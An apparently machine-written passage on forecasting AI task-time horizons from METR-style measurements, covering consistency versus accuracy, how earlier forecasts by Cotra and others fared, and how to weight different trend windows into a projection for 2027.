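A model can become more useful while its consistency score stays flat. Suppose an old model always succeeds on a third of tasks, succeeds half the time on another third and never succeeds on the rest. A new model always succeeds on the first two groups and succeeds half the time on the third. Accuracy rises from 50% to 83%, but the tracker's consistency measure averages 0.67 for both models, because each has one group of tasks with unpredictable results. A customer who needs the model to succeed every time can now use it for twice as many tasks.

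Consistency also depends on the kind of work, as the earlier comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Forecasters should therefore not assume that reliability will improve at the same pace as the 50% horizon, or that it will stay the same.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the best 50% horizon at the end of the year. The long trend implied a little less than 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 because progress might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. By 5 March, she already thought these numbers were much too low because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, progress had reached her 80th percentile by September, and she was right to raise her forecast but didn't raise it enough.

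A forecast based on data from 2019 to April 2026 fell behind even faster. It predicted how well models would do without chain of thought, or without writing out their reasoning before they answer. Its median prediction was that the 50% horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, although the estimate is rough because the model did so well on the tasks.

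Experts have also overestimated the speed of progress. Naam notes that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario from 2025, had models by now completing tasks that take people months, on a scale like METR's. A work week is well short of that. People are more likely to write about a surprising miss than a roughly accurate forecast, so these examples don't show how often experts update too little.

### The case for each window

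Forecasters who follow the recent window can point to its better fit to recent results and to a change in how developers train models. Older models are weak evidence about systems trained in a new way, just as the example agent's thousand old tasks were weak evidence about the update. AI's help with research may be a second cause of the faster progress. A METR study estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the speed-up to that help. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, describes some forecasters' surprise at this estimate, including one who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

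The estimate for Anthropic relies partly on unreleased models, and thezvi accepts that the public ones alone could be read as a single step up at Claude Mythos. Naam cites an analysis by two economists that attributes much of the acceleration to higher spending. The recent period will have been a poor guide to future progress if the pace falls once spending stops rising so quickly, or if gains stay confined to work that a computer can check. METR's November results hint at the second possibility. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful.

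The long window includes several changes of method, from GPT-2 to reasoning models, so it averages over bursts and slower periods. It also allows for an end to the current burst. *METR Time Horizons*, which estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year and earlier growth at about threefold, forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. As long as reinforcement learning uses a small share of a developer's computing power, the developer can increase the amount it uses much faster than the total computing budget. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a fixed budget and grows tenfold each year, it would use the whole budget after two years.

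But this argument implies a slowdown that METR's results don't yet show. The 196-day trend is also strongly influenced by models whose horizons were measured in seconds, and it was too low for both Opus 4.6 and Astra. If new models keep exceeding the trend after reinforcement learning becomes a large part of training costs, there will be little reason to keep using it for this measure.

The since-2023 window is a sensible starting point between the two because it has more data than the shortest window and its doubling time has been stable. That doubling time was 131 days in January and 129 days in a later METR results file, which Poleg charts. A forecaster might give the since-2023 window half the weight, the since-2024 window 30% and the full series 20%. If the starting point is 40 hours in September 2026, the three trends reach 277, 695 and 145 hours respectively a year later. Averaging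 their logarithms with those weights gives a forecast of about 320 hours, or eight work weeks.

At 80% success, the ratios in the table would reduce that forecast to between 40 and 90 hours, and it would apply only to tasks like METR's. A buyer with messier work should start from the success rate on their own tasks. The forecaster should give the full series much more weight if the best model's 50% horizon is near 150 hours in September 2027, and shift toward the since-2024 window if it is near 700 hours.
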